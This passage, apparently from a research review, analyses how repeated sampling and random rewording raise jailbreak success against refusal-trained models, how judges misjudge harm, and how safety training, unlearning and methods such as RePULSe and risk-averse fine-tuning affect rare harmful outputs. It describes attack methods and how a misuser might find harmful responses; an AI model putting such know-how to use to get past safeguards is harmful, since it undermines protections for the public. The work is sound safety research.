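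Beyer and colleagues used a correction of this kind in their work on sampling in deliberate attacks. They estimated the judge's precision from runs in which it had flagged only one response, since these were the most likely to be false alarms. The correction lowered the many-sample rates considerably in some settings, but they stayed well above the rates for one greedy response. It often lowered the many-sample rate by less than the greedy rate, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. Picking the worst of many samples magnifies judge errors most when harm is rare, so this result is reassuring about prompts that repeatedly produce harmful responses, but not about prompts with only one flagged response in 10,000.

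### Can a misuser find and use the worst response?

When a judge wrongly flags harmless responses, a tester gets a wrong estimate of harm, and a misuser has to search through useless answers. Suppose three of 10,000 responses are harmful. A judge that flags 3.7% of harmless responses would leave the misuser with about 370 false leads to read, while one that flags 0.06% would leave about six, though it might miss some of the three harmful responses. Misusers can run the same open-weight judges as researchers, so the volume of text alone is not much protection.

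Knowing whether an answer is correct is harder. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish harassment, where the text itself may do the harm, from help with a harmful activity, which may have to be accurate and practical. When a misuser needs accurate instructions and can't check them, more samples also bring more answers that seem plausible but are useless. The exception is a task where answers are easy and safe to try, because the misuser can test many of them without understanding them.

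Most harm labels don't measure whether the instructions in a response would work. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model complied, and could mark instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice. Biroli cut every response off at 96 tokens, well under a hundred words, which is enough to show whether the model complied but rarely enough for complete instructions.

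Graded scores say somewhat more about what the rare compliant responses contain. The StrongREJECT judge used by Nguyen and colleagues rated how specific (s) and how convincing (c) each answer was, both from 1 to 5, and gave any response other than a refusal a score of

(s + c − 2)/8

An answer rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, just below that study's success threshold. A fluent, detailed and wrong answer can score 1. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure, which is cautious for a single response but adds to the upward bias when a tester keeps the highest-scoring of many responses.

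The highest score overstates harm even if the judge is accurate on average. Suppose every response to a prompt deserves a harm score of 0.3, and the judge's scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 scores will be about 0.55 on average, and the highest of 10,000 about 0.69, although all the responses are equally harmful. A second, independent grading of the top-scoring response would remove most of this error.

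Human grades suggest that many compliant responses are weak. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted the top three as harmful. Each level was rarer than the one below it, so partial answers with caveats or missing steps outnumbered complete ones. These responses came mostly from attacks, and the labels don't separate prompts that often yield harm from those that rarely do, so they don't show whether a compliant response that appears once in 10,000 samples is typically worse than those a model gives more readily.

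## Models compared before and after safety training

The best way to find out how safety training affects the many-sample rate would be to test one model after each stage of training, starting with its base version, which only continues text. A tester could sample the same harmful requests thousands of times at each stage and see which stage lowered the curve of that rate against the number of samples, and which changed its slope. Some developers release these intermediate versions, but no known published study has tested them this way.

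The studies closest to a direct test compare a base model with its finished chat version, or a chat model with and without extra safety training. Studies of unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) also compare models before and after the training.

### A base model and its chat version

Biroli fitted the log-normal law to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and the "instruct" version that Alibaba trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The fit describes each version by the mean and spread of a "barrier", −log p, which is higher for safer prompts.

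| Version | Mean barrier | Standard deviation | Typical p | Tries for an even chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 0.012 | 56 |

Training cut the typical p (the median across prompts) about 40-fold. The spread also grew more than fivefold, so training lowered p far more for some prompts than for others.

The fitted values imply a many-sample rate for any N. The next table gives these rates, along with those of an imaginary model in which training cut every prompt's p by the same factor of 40:

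| | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Instruct | 5% | 24% | 63% | 93% | 99.6% |
| Base with every p cut 40-fold | 1.3% | 12% | 70% | over 99.9% | about 100% |

These figures are calculated, but the last one for the instruct model is close to a measured result. In a separate run of 10,000 attempts per prompt, the judge flagged at least one response for 396 of 400 prompts (99%).

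Training greatly lowered the ASR at up to 100 attempts but hardly lowered it at 10,000. It still greatly increased the number of attempts needed to reach a high ASR. The base model reaches about 99% in ten attempts, while the instruct model needs about 7,000.

Comparing the real model with the imaginary one isolates the effect of the wider spread. A uniform cut would have given a lower single-sample harm rate, 1.3% instead of 5%, because it would have left no prompts with a high p. But after 1,000 attempts almost every prompt would have produced harm, whereas about 7% of the real model's prompts had not. If these fits are right, training changed the slope of the curve as well as its level, and the change in slope accounts for nearly all the protection left at 1,000 attempts.

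### Where the added protection comes from

Biroli's experiments made small random changes to the input between attempts, so the model splits the barrier into two parts. In the formula p = exp(−α − η/T), α is the same for every version of a prompt, while η varies from version to version. For a given prompt, η follows an exponential distribution with rate β, so at temperature T = 1 the average of e^(−η) over versions is β/(1 + β).

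The typical α rose from 0.56 in the base model to 2.14 in the instruct model, which cut p about fivefold. The typical β fell from 7.6 to 0.12, which lowered the average of e^(−η) from 0.88 to 0.11 and cut p by about another factor of eight. Together, these changes account for roughly the 40-fold cut in the typical p.

In the base model, η is small and all versions of a prompt are about equally risky, but in the instruct model their risk varies widely. For a typical prompt, half of the versions have a p below 0.0005, but a few have a p near 0.1, which raises the average to about 0.013. So this kind of training may protect better than the fitted rates suggest against a user who keeps sending the same version.

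### How far to trust the comparison

The random changes raise p, and Biroli tuned their strength so that an instruct model's typical p would fall between 1% and 5%. Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B received changes of the same strength, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the instruct model's p of 0.012 partly results from that tuning.

In tests on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, halving the strength of the changes raised the mean barrier from 3.01 to 6.77 on the same 100 prompts, which lowers the typical p from 0.049 to 0.0011. The standard deviation rose from 0.50 to 1.60. The size of the cut and the spread therefore both depend on the strength chosen. With plainly worded requests, Angell and colleagues found harm on 17% of a list within 100 samples of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Biroli's fit implies 63%. The lists and judges differ, but the gap is in the expected direction.

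A second weakness is that Biroli scored the base model only with the lenient judge, most of whose flags on the 3-billion-parameter model were false alarms. The 7-billion-parameter instruct model also has stricter labels, which count a response as harmful only if two judges agree. With these labels, the mean barrier rises from 4.40 to 6.74, the typical p falls to about 0.001, and 43 of the 400 prompts produce no harmful response in 10,000 attempts.

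False alarms probably make the training look less effective than it was. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses from either version. That would barely change the base model's p of 0.49, but it would account for most of the instruct model's 0.012, and the true reduction in p would be well over 100-fold. This may not hold if the judge makes many more mistakes on the base model, which is possible because a base model often continues a request without answering it.

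The comparison also includes the effects of everything else Alibaba did between the two versions. Training a model to follow instructions can make it better at answering harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so safety training may have offset an increase in p that these figures don't show.

Biroli's other fits suggest that the method of safety training may affect the spread of barriers. Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B have similar mean barriers, 3.03 and 2.75, but their standard deviations are 0.69 and 1.89. After 1,000 attempts, nearly every Gemma prompt would have produced harm, while about 1.5% of Llama prompts would not have. Biroli notes that Meta trained on fixed pairs of responses, while Google used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. However, the random changes also differed in strength between the two models, which alone could alter the spread. Biroli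 leaves the link to training methods for later work.

### Extra safety training on the same chat model

A cleaner comparison takes a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests and gives it one more round of safety training. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong did this with five methods and tested two of the resulting sets of models on thousands of randomly reworded prompts.

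The first method, recovery training, uses examples like those Qi and colleagues proposed, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening. Two others are forms of adversarial training. One trains the model to refuse even when the numerical form of its input is disturbed, and the other does the same with disturbances to the model's internal activity. DeepRefusal suppresses the main internal signal for refusal at random points, so the model learns to refuse without it. Coalson and Hong's own "fail-closed" method suppresses every refusal signal found so far, trains the model to form a new one, and repeats the process ten times.

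The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful response. The "plain" columns use one response to each of 200 requests in their original wording. The other columns use repeated random rewording.

| Extra training | Llama2-7B, plain | 1,200 attempts | 7,200 attempts | Gemma2-2B, plain | 1,200 attempts | 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 91.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 73.9% | 82.0% |
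| Recovery training | 0.0% | 40.7% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial, input | 0.0% | 17.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial, internal | 0.0% | 9.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 11.7% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Fail-closed | 0.0% | 8.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |

All ten retrained models had a lower rate than the original on plain requests and at every number of attempts, and the reductions at 7,200 attempts were large. This is the strongest evidence that safety training that lowers the single-sample rate can also lower the many-sample rate.

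The plain test gives almost no indication of the many-sample rate. All five retrained versions of Llama2-7B scored 0 out of 200 on it, but their rates after 7,200 attempts ranged from 14% to 58%. The ranking of the methods also differed between models. Recovery training left the highest many-sample rate on Llama2-7B but one of the lower rates on Gemma2-2B, where adversarial training on the input did much worse than every other method.

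Harder tests don't reliably predict the many-sample rate either. Coalson and Hong also averaged the success rates of six deliberate attacks. On Llama2-7B, recovery training had a lower average than adversarial training on the input (2.2% against 8.8%), but its many-sample rate was more than twice as high. On Gemma2-2B, the two forms of adversarial training had nearly equal averages of 3.4% and 3.3%, but many-sample rates of 48% and 10%.

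Small differences in the table mean little. Every rate at 7,200 attempts is a multiple of 2%, which suggests the test used about 50 requests, so a two-point gap may come from a single request.

Some of the reduction may also come from models refusing more requests of all kinds. Coalson and Hong tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original Gemma2-2B answered 98% of them, but only 34% with DeepRefusal, which had the lowest many-sample rate on that model. With the fail-closed method, it answered 88%, and its many-sample rate was four points higher than with DeepRefusal. Adversarial training on internal activity reduced the share that Llama2-7B answered from 72% to 10%. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero at any N, so a many-sample rate means little without a measure of usefulness.

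### Level or slope?

In rough estimates from the same data, extra training appears to make the slope shallower. Between 1,200 and 7,200 attempts, the gap between the original Llama2-7B's ASR and 100% shrank from 8.6 to 2.0 points, a power-law exponent of about 0.8. For the five retrained versions, the exponent is between 0.03 and 0.2. For Gemma2-2B, retraining lowers it from about 0.2 to between 0.02 and 0.14.

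Under a power law, these figures would mean that training moved p close to zero for a larger share of prompts. An equal cut in every p could also produce them under the log-normal law, because it delays the steeper part of the curve. Rates for the original models at fewer than 1,200 attempts would help distinguish the two explanations, but Coalson and Hong's results start at 1,200.

Earlier evidence on slope is informal. In late 2024, researchers who used random rewording compared a Llama 3 model with a version trained with circuit breakers. They said circuit breaking changed the slope a little, whereas adversarial training in an earlier study of a different attack had moved the curve down without changing its slope. The version with circuit breaking still gave harmful responses to many requests after enough attempts. Judge errors on its garbled output may have distorted the slope. Coalson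 and Hong did not test circuit breaking, so there is no newer comparison.

Training a model to reason at length before it answers is another possible defence, because it gives the model a chance to recognise a harmful request. The many-sample harm rate would level off as attempts increase only if the reasoning always failed on the same requests rather than at random.

The available figures are old and can't distinguish these cases. In tests from late 2024, 3,000 randomly reworded attempts produced harmful responses to 69% of requests from OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, compared with nearly 90% from GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Coalson and Hong excluded reasoning models from their own experiments and note that such models may use different internal mechanisms to refuse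 requests.

### Unlearning and repeated questions

Unlearning studies have an advantage over all of these comparisons because researchers ask the model exactly the same question many times both before and after training. In unlearning, a developer tries to remove specific information, such as private details or dangerous technical knowledge, from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. A response "leaks" if it contains that information.

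Greedy decoding can hide leaks of information a model was trained to forget, just as it hides harmful responses. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model seemed to have forgotten the books under greedy decoding, but sampled responses still contained correct answers.

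They measured the risk by calculating an upper limit on p for each question. If S of n responses leak, the limit is the 1 − α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S, where α is the accepted chance of error. For 38% of the Harry Potter questions, the limit was above 10%.

That figure means that a p above 10% could not be ruled out for those questions, though it is easy to misread as a leak rate. How alarming it is depends on n, the number of responses. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p reaches 10% with nearly 90 leaks in 1,024 responses, but also with no leaks in 28.

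Scholten and colleagues also compared unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, which lets researchers control exactly what a model has learned about them. For one question, they sampled 1,024 responses from each model and scored how closely each matched the true answer. Pairs of methods with identical scores under greedy decoding had very different distributions of sampled scores. For two methods, the average sampled score matched the greedy score, but individual scores varied widely around it.

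To fix this, they trained the model to vary its answers less on the questions it should forget, so that sampled answers would resemble the greedy one. They added a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, and a small term with the opposite effect to preserve variety elsewhere. In their tests, this sharply reduced the variation in leakage with little loss of usefulness.

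### Leakage from one response to 128

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) later measured whole curves in *Leak@k*. They define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of k responses, which is the worst-of-N score applied to unlearning. When each response either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the same as ASR@k.

They drew 200 responses to each question and estimated leak@k from them for k up to 128. If c of n responses leak, the estimate for that question is

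1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The formula gives the share of all possible batches of k that contain at least one leak. It is correct on average and varies less than the result from a single batch of k. It is still sensitive to single responses when k is close to n. With one leak in 200 responses, the estimate at k = 128 is 64%, so one mistake by the judge can raise a question's score from zero to 64%.

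Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise each curve by its starting level, L₁, and a slope, γ, in the formula

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ)

This is a power law for the gap, with exponent γ. The table gives their results on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off. An automated classifier labelled each response by whether it implied the correct answer.

| Model | 1 response | 16 | 64 | 128 | γ |
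|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 88.6% | 0.359 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 0.223 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 58.9% | 71.2% | 76.4% | 0.229 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 49.6% | 55.2% | 0.135 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 48.0% | 60.2% | 0.141 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 0.006 |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 56.5% | 62.2% | 0.155 |

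NPO, or negative preference optimisation, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other unlearning methods. All three lowered both leakage at every k and the fitted slope.

LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one response (k = 1), but more often with 128. This is probably because LoUK left a small chance of a leak on many questions, while BLUR-NPO left a larger chance on fewer. The fitted slopes, 0.141 and 0.135, barely reflect this difference because a single exponent doesn't describe LoUK's curve. LoUK's exponent, measured between neighbouring values of k, rises from about 0.05 at the smallest values to nearly 0.4 at the largest.

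A similar reversal appears on MUSE-News, a set of questions about news articles. A version of NPO with extra training on leaked responses scored 0.15 with one response, slightly worse than BLUR-NPO's 0.12. With 16 responses, it scored 0.50, better than BLUR-NPO's 0.54. So the method that does better with one response can do worse with many, even with the same starting model and the same questions.

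In the later test, NPO with the entropy penalty that Scholten and colleagues proposed leaked slightly more than NPO alone at every k. That test used a different model, and Scholten and colleagues had also lowered the temperature automatically when the model was confident, so its results don't directly contradict theirs. The later results do suggest that making answers less varied is not enough to reduce leaks. If training concentrates probability on an answer that leaks, less variety makes the leak more frequent.

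### What the control model reveals

The developer of the model in the table's last row retrained it from scratch without the facts, yet it still answered 16.9% of questions correctly with one response and 62.2% with 128. Correct answers in the other rows may therefore not show that those models remember the facts. Some TOFU questions are easy to guess, such as those about an author's field, and the classifier may also accept wrong answers.

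After 128 responses, BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked no more than this control, so their rising curves don't show that the models had kept the facts. NPO's 74.5% is about 12 points above the control, so the NPO model probably did keep some. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that nearly all current methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but much of the rise they report would have occurred even if the models remembered none of the facts.

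Guessing is an even larger problem for multiple-choice tests, which researchers use to check whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge. Picking at random among four options finds the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also let the models answer in their own words on WMDP, a test of hazardous biology and other subjects. With the unlearning method RMU, leakage still rose with the number of samples when randomness was high, but hardly rose when it was low. The model trained with NPO leaked nothing in that test, but only because NPO had damaged it so badly that its responses were gibberish.

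RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, samples the model repeatedly during training and trains against the responses that leak. On TOFU, the trained model leaked far less often than the control model, which had never learned the answers, even with 128 responses. It also scored slightly better than the original model on questions it was supposed to remember. Because it gave the right answers less often than the control, it has learned to avoid them, which is closer to refusal than to forgetting.

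### From leaks to refusals

Some of these findings should carry over to refusals, because the mechanism is similar. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, sampling one sensitive token makes the model much more confident about the rest of the answer. A harmful opening had a similar effect on the safety-trained model that Qi and colleagues tested.

Scholten and colleagues also applied their method to harmful requests. They tested three open-weight models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and drew 1,024 responses to individual requests. For the requests they plotted, the average sampled response was considerably more harmful than the greedy one. This confirms that greedy tests can be misleading for refusals, but the results don't show how much safety training helped because the researchers didn't test earlier versions of the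 models.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret their repeated-sampling results similarly, suggesting that conventional safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion". Their Llama 2 results fit this description, but they also did not compare the model with a version without safety training.

The unlearning figures themselves may not apply to refusal training, for two reasons. First, a leak has to match a particular fact, whereas a harmful request usually has many harmful answers, and training that makes one of them improbable may leave the others as likely as before. In that respect, refusal training has the harder task. Second, a lucky guess at an author's field counts as a leak, but a model can hardly guess detailed harmful instructions that it doesn't know, so guessing alone should produce harmful answers much less often than it produces leaks.

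The unlearning curves also stop at 128 responses, by which point even good methods on TOFU had leaked on more than half of the questions. Refusals are usually much less likely than unlearning to fail on any one try. In tests by Angell and colleagues, most of the requests that eventually got a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B took more than 100 samples. A before-and-after study of refusals would therefore have to sample each version far more often to cover the same part of the curve.

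## Training aimed at rare harmful outputs

Rare harmful responses are hard to train away, as well as hard to measure. Reinforcement learning works on responses the model itself produces. If a kind of harmful response has a probability of 0.00001, it appears about once in 100,000 samples, and the reward model can't penalise it until it appears.

### Why reinforcement learning slows down

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in the direction of the policy gradient:

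E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

Here y is a response sampled from the model, π(y) is its probability and r(y) is its reward. The baseline b is often the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more probable, so training makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable.

Splitting the average into harmful and harmless responses shows where the harm probability p comes in:

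p · E[(r − b) ∇log π | harmful] + (1 − p) · E[(r − b) ∇log π | harmless]

The update against each sampled harmful response stays as strong as before, but these updates become rarer as training succeeds because the factor p shrinks.

Suppose that training can adjust only the log-odds of harm, and that every harmful response earns Δ less than every harmless one. The gradient is then −Δp(1 − p). For small p, this makes p fall at a rate of about Δp², so 1/p grows steadily with the amount of training, t:

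1/p ≈ 1/p₀ + Δt

where p₀ is the starting value. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 900/Δ units of training, but going from 0.00001 to 0.000001 takes 900,000/Δ. Each tenfold cut takes ten times as much training as the one before. A tenfold larger penalty buys only one more tenfold cut, and Zhao and colleagues note that penalising bad outputs more heavily usually lowers average performance.

A real model's parameters affect many responses at once, so p can fall even when the model has sampled no harmful response. Zhao and colleagues describe two indirect ways this can happen. Raising the probability of some responses lowers that of others, because probabilities add up to one, and training against one response may generalise to similar ones. With a KL penalty, even the best possible model has a nonzero p, but the slowdown can stop training well before p gets that low.

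### A second model that looks for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to sample bad responses on purpose. Their method, RePULSe, trains two models together. The main model learns from its own responses as usual. The second model, which can start as a copy of the first, learns to produce responses with low rewards, and training then makes those responses less probable in the main model. The loss to be minimised is

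−E_π[r(y)] + a · E_σ[log π(y)]

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second, σ is a distribution that favours bad responses, and a is the weight of this term. Training treats the samples from σ as fixed examples and lowers their probability, whereas supervised training would raise it.

To get σ, Zhao and colleagues multiply the main model's probabilities by a factor that grows as the reward falls:

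σ(y) = π(y) exp(−c·r(y)) / Z

The number c sets how strongly σ favours low rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In an invented example, a model almost always gives a harmless response with a reward of 5, but once in 100,000 responses it gives a harmful one with a reward of −5. Under σ, the harmful response has a probability of about 18% when c = 1 and over 99.9% when c = 2.

Sampling from σ exactly is impractical, so the second model, q, supplies approximate samples. Each sample gets a weight proportional to π(y) exp(−c·r(y))/q(y), and the weights for a prompt add up to one. This correction guides training, while Angell and colleagues used a similar one to estimate rare probabilities. Zhao and colleagues chose an objective for q that penalises it for missing any kind of bad response, because a q that kept repeating one insult would be of little use.

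In the simplified case where training adjusts only the log-odds, the new term lowers them at a constant rate as long as q keeps producing harmful responses. The harm probability then falls exponentially, so each tenfold reduction takes the same amount of training.

In an earlier version, Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad responses, with the average reward of those responses as the baseline. This failed because some bad responses scored above that average, so training made them more probable, and the main model soon learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst.

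### The two-token experiment

To check the explanation, Zhao and colleagues used a problem small enough that they could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT-2 continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list of mostly swear words.

Two standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, quickly cut the probability of a bad output but then made little further progress. With RePULSe, that probability kept falling and ended much lower. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so a developer watching only that average would have seen little difference between them.

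Despite the equal reward, the model no longer wrote well. This experiment had no KL penalty, and by the end typical outputs were "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a strong KL penalty, the model wrote phrases such as "world leader" and "college professor", and RePULSe still reached lower probabilities of bad outputs than REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

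### The main experiments

The larger experiments used two small chat models, trained on a mix of 20,000 adversarial and ordinary prompts. A separate reward model scored the responses in each experiment.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Approximate range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
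| Reward that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test in each run | 10,000 new prompts, 5 responses each | 2,500 new prompts, 4 responses each |
| Runs averaged | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues plotted the average return against the share of bad outputs for many choices of a, c and the learning rate. In the second setting, RePULSe gave better trade-offs between the two than the alternatives. In the first, it did so where bad outputs were rarest. The alternatives included PPO, REINFORCE with and without an extra penalty, and a version of RePULSe that reweighted the main model's own responses instead of using a second model. The comparison with that version suggests that some of the gain comes from searching for bad outputs, not just from giving them extra weight.

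They also measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of responses in the first setting and the worst 0.3% in the second. They chose these percentages to give rewards similar to those of the bad outputs, so very roughly one response in 10,000 was bad in the first setting and three in 1,000 in the second. At one in 10,000, a run's 50,000 test responses would contain only about five bad outputs, so averaging over runs matters.

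With four or five responses per prompt, the test can't show how p varies between prompts, so it leaves the many-sample rate almost undetermined.

RePULSe needs samples from both models, which roughly doubles the computation for each update. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. When they gave every method the same number of updates instead, RePULSe's advantage grew.

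The fair comparison favours RePULSe partly because the KL penalties were strong and the standard methods had nearly stopped improving. With weaker penalties, RePULSe after two passes through the prompts could still beat the standard methods after two passes, but it did much worse than the standard methods after four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win with enough training, but they lacked the computing power to check.

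Their robustness test comes closest to measuring a many-sample rate. They ran an automated attack on each of ten new prompts and drew 1,000 responses to each attacked prompt. An attack succeeded if any response scored below the threshold for a bad output, so the test measured ASR@1,000 under attack. RePULSe appeared to lower this rate, though in the second setting mainly at higher values of a. With only ten prompts, each prompt changes the rate in a run by ten percentage points. The test also included no unattacked requests.

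A more basic weakness is that the same reward model guided training and decided which outputs were bad, so both the training and the test would miss a harmful response that it scored well. Zhao and colleagues set the reward thresholds low to avoid counting nonsense as harm, and acknowledge that this caused them to miss some bad outputs.

Scaling up may be harder than the small experiments suggest. A well-trained commercial model already gives very few bad outputs, which leaves the second model little to learn from. The second model is also harmful by design, so a capable one would be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

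In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem likely to turn harmful. They use the samples to estimate rare probabilities, not to train the model. In principle, training with a loss like RePULSe's could use the same samples, so it wouldn't need a second, harmful model to find bad outputs.

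### Learning from the worst share of responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single model and changes which of its responses it learns from. The method maximises the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average over all outcomes.

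At each step, the model answers a batch of prompts, and training uses only the responses with the lowest returns. A model trained only on failures might never learn what a good response is, so Chaudhary and colleagues begin with supervised training on good examples. They then use every response in the batch for the first steps of reinforcement learning and gradually reduce the share they use, keeping those with the lowest returns.

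The lowest returns in a batch come from prompts that often go wrong and from rare bad responses to prompts that usually go well. The first source tends to dominate, so the method mainly targets the worst prompts. Suppose a tenth of the prompts produce harm half the time and the rest produce it once in 10,000 times. A batch of 1,000 prompts, each answered once, would contain on average about 50 harmful responses from the first group and 0.09 from the second.

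This method is also subject to the sampling limit. Keeping the worst fifth of a batch gives the harmful responses in it up to five times the weight, but doesn't make the model produce more of them. The settings Chaudhary and colleagues compared kept between 20% and 40% of the batch, far more than one response in 10,000.

They tested the method on GPT-2, an early text predictor, which had to finish film reviews positively and continue online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the prompts with the worst scores, where higher is better:

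| Task | Original GPT-2 | Standard reinforcement learning | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on film reviews is the largest but the least certain, because the scores varied a lot across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The gains on the other two tasks are much larger than the variation between runs.

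The side effects were small. Perplexity, which measures how improbable ordinary text is under the model, was 7% higher on film reviews than with standard reinforcement learning. It was 4% higher for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in a single training run. The variety of the generated text hardly changed. A smaller α gave higher rewards but also higher perplexity.

Chaudhary and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can improve behaviour on difficult prompts with fairly few resources. However, the paper reports no rates for many samples per prompt, so the results don't show whether rare responses also improve. Neither model was a chat model that refuses requests.

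*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same measure separately for each prompt, over many responses to it, so this version does target rare outputs. If each response is either harmful, with probability p, or harmless, then harmful responses make up p/α of the worst share α, up to 100%. With α = 0.001 and p = 0.0001, that is 10%, while ASR@1,000 is 9.5%. Per-prompt training with α = 1/N would therefore come close to training on ASR@N. But finding the worst thousandth of the responses to one prompt takes thousands of samples, and the method would then discard nearly all of them.

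### Limiting how many prompts get worse

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) addresses a different problem. Later training for some other purpose can undo a model's refusals. Developers often guard against this by limiting the average damage on a set of safety examples, but an average can hide severe damage to a few. If the loss rises by 2 on five of 100 examples and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.1.

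They therefore limit the share of examples that suffer more than a set amount of damage. Each safety example pairs a request with a good reply. The loss on it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that reply, and Δℓ is the rise in this loss since the later training began. The constraint is

share of examples with Δℓ > τ ≤ α

In the main experiments τ was 0.1 and α was 0.05, so the constraint allowed the probability of the good reply to fall by more than about 10% on at most 5% of the examples. At each step, the method takes the ordinary training update and, if that update would risk violating the constraint, makes the smallest correction that avoids the risk.

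A count of violations jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and can't guide gradual training, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth upper bound. For each example they use max(1 + 10(Δℓ − 0.1), 0), where Δℓ is the rise in loss. This simplifies to max(10Δℓ, 0), so capping its average at 0.05 is the same as capping the average rise in loss at 0.005, with falls counted as zero. With these settings, the method is less focused on the tail than its description suggests. It differs from an ordinary limit on the average mainly because falls in loss on some examples can't offset rises on others.

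In the experiments, three chat models learned ordinary tasks from 1,000 examples, to which the researchers added harmful requests with harmful answers. In the main tests, these made up half of the data. The researchers then drew one response to each of 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the chance that each response was harmful. A response counted as harmful if the estimate was above 0.4. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B when the task was to classify film reviews:

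| | Harmful responses | 90th percentile of estimates | 99th percentile | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task training | 35.0% | 0.738 | 0.961 | 94.0% |
| Ordinary task training | 54.6% | 0.890 | 0.992 | 97.3% |
| Chance-constrained | 34.0% | 0.726 | 0.947 | 95.7% |

The method prevented the damage with little loss of performance on this task. On school mathematics, the same model's harmful share was 36.0% with the method and 63.7% with ordinary training, but its accuracy was 26.7% instead of 63.3%. The larger Qwen-3.5-9B lost no accuracy, scoring 32.5% with the method and 30.0% with ordinary training. Each training step takes roughly twice as long with the method.

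The percentiles describe the worst prompts, judged from a single response to each, and do not directly measure p. Harm was also common to begin with. The method preserved a harmful share of about 35% for Qwen-3.5-4B and 79% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The constraint itself gives little protection against rare harm. Suppose p rises from 0.00001 to 0.004 on every prompt, and the probability of every harmless reply shrinks in proportion. The loss on each good reply then rises by only about 0.004, which satisfies even the stricter smooth version of the constraint, but ASR@100 rises from 0.1% to 33%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future work apply the constraint to the model's own responses, which would address part of this problem.

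| Method | Tail it targets | Cost | Many-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePULSe | Rare outputs for each prompt | About twice the computation per update, and some average return | ASR@1,000 on ten prompts, under attack only |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning | Mostly the worst prompts | Perplexity 4% to 7% higher | None reported |
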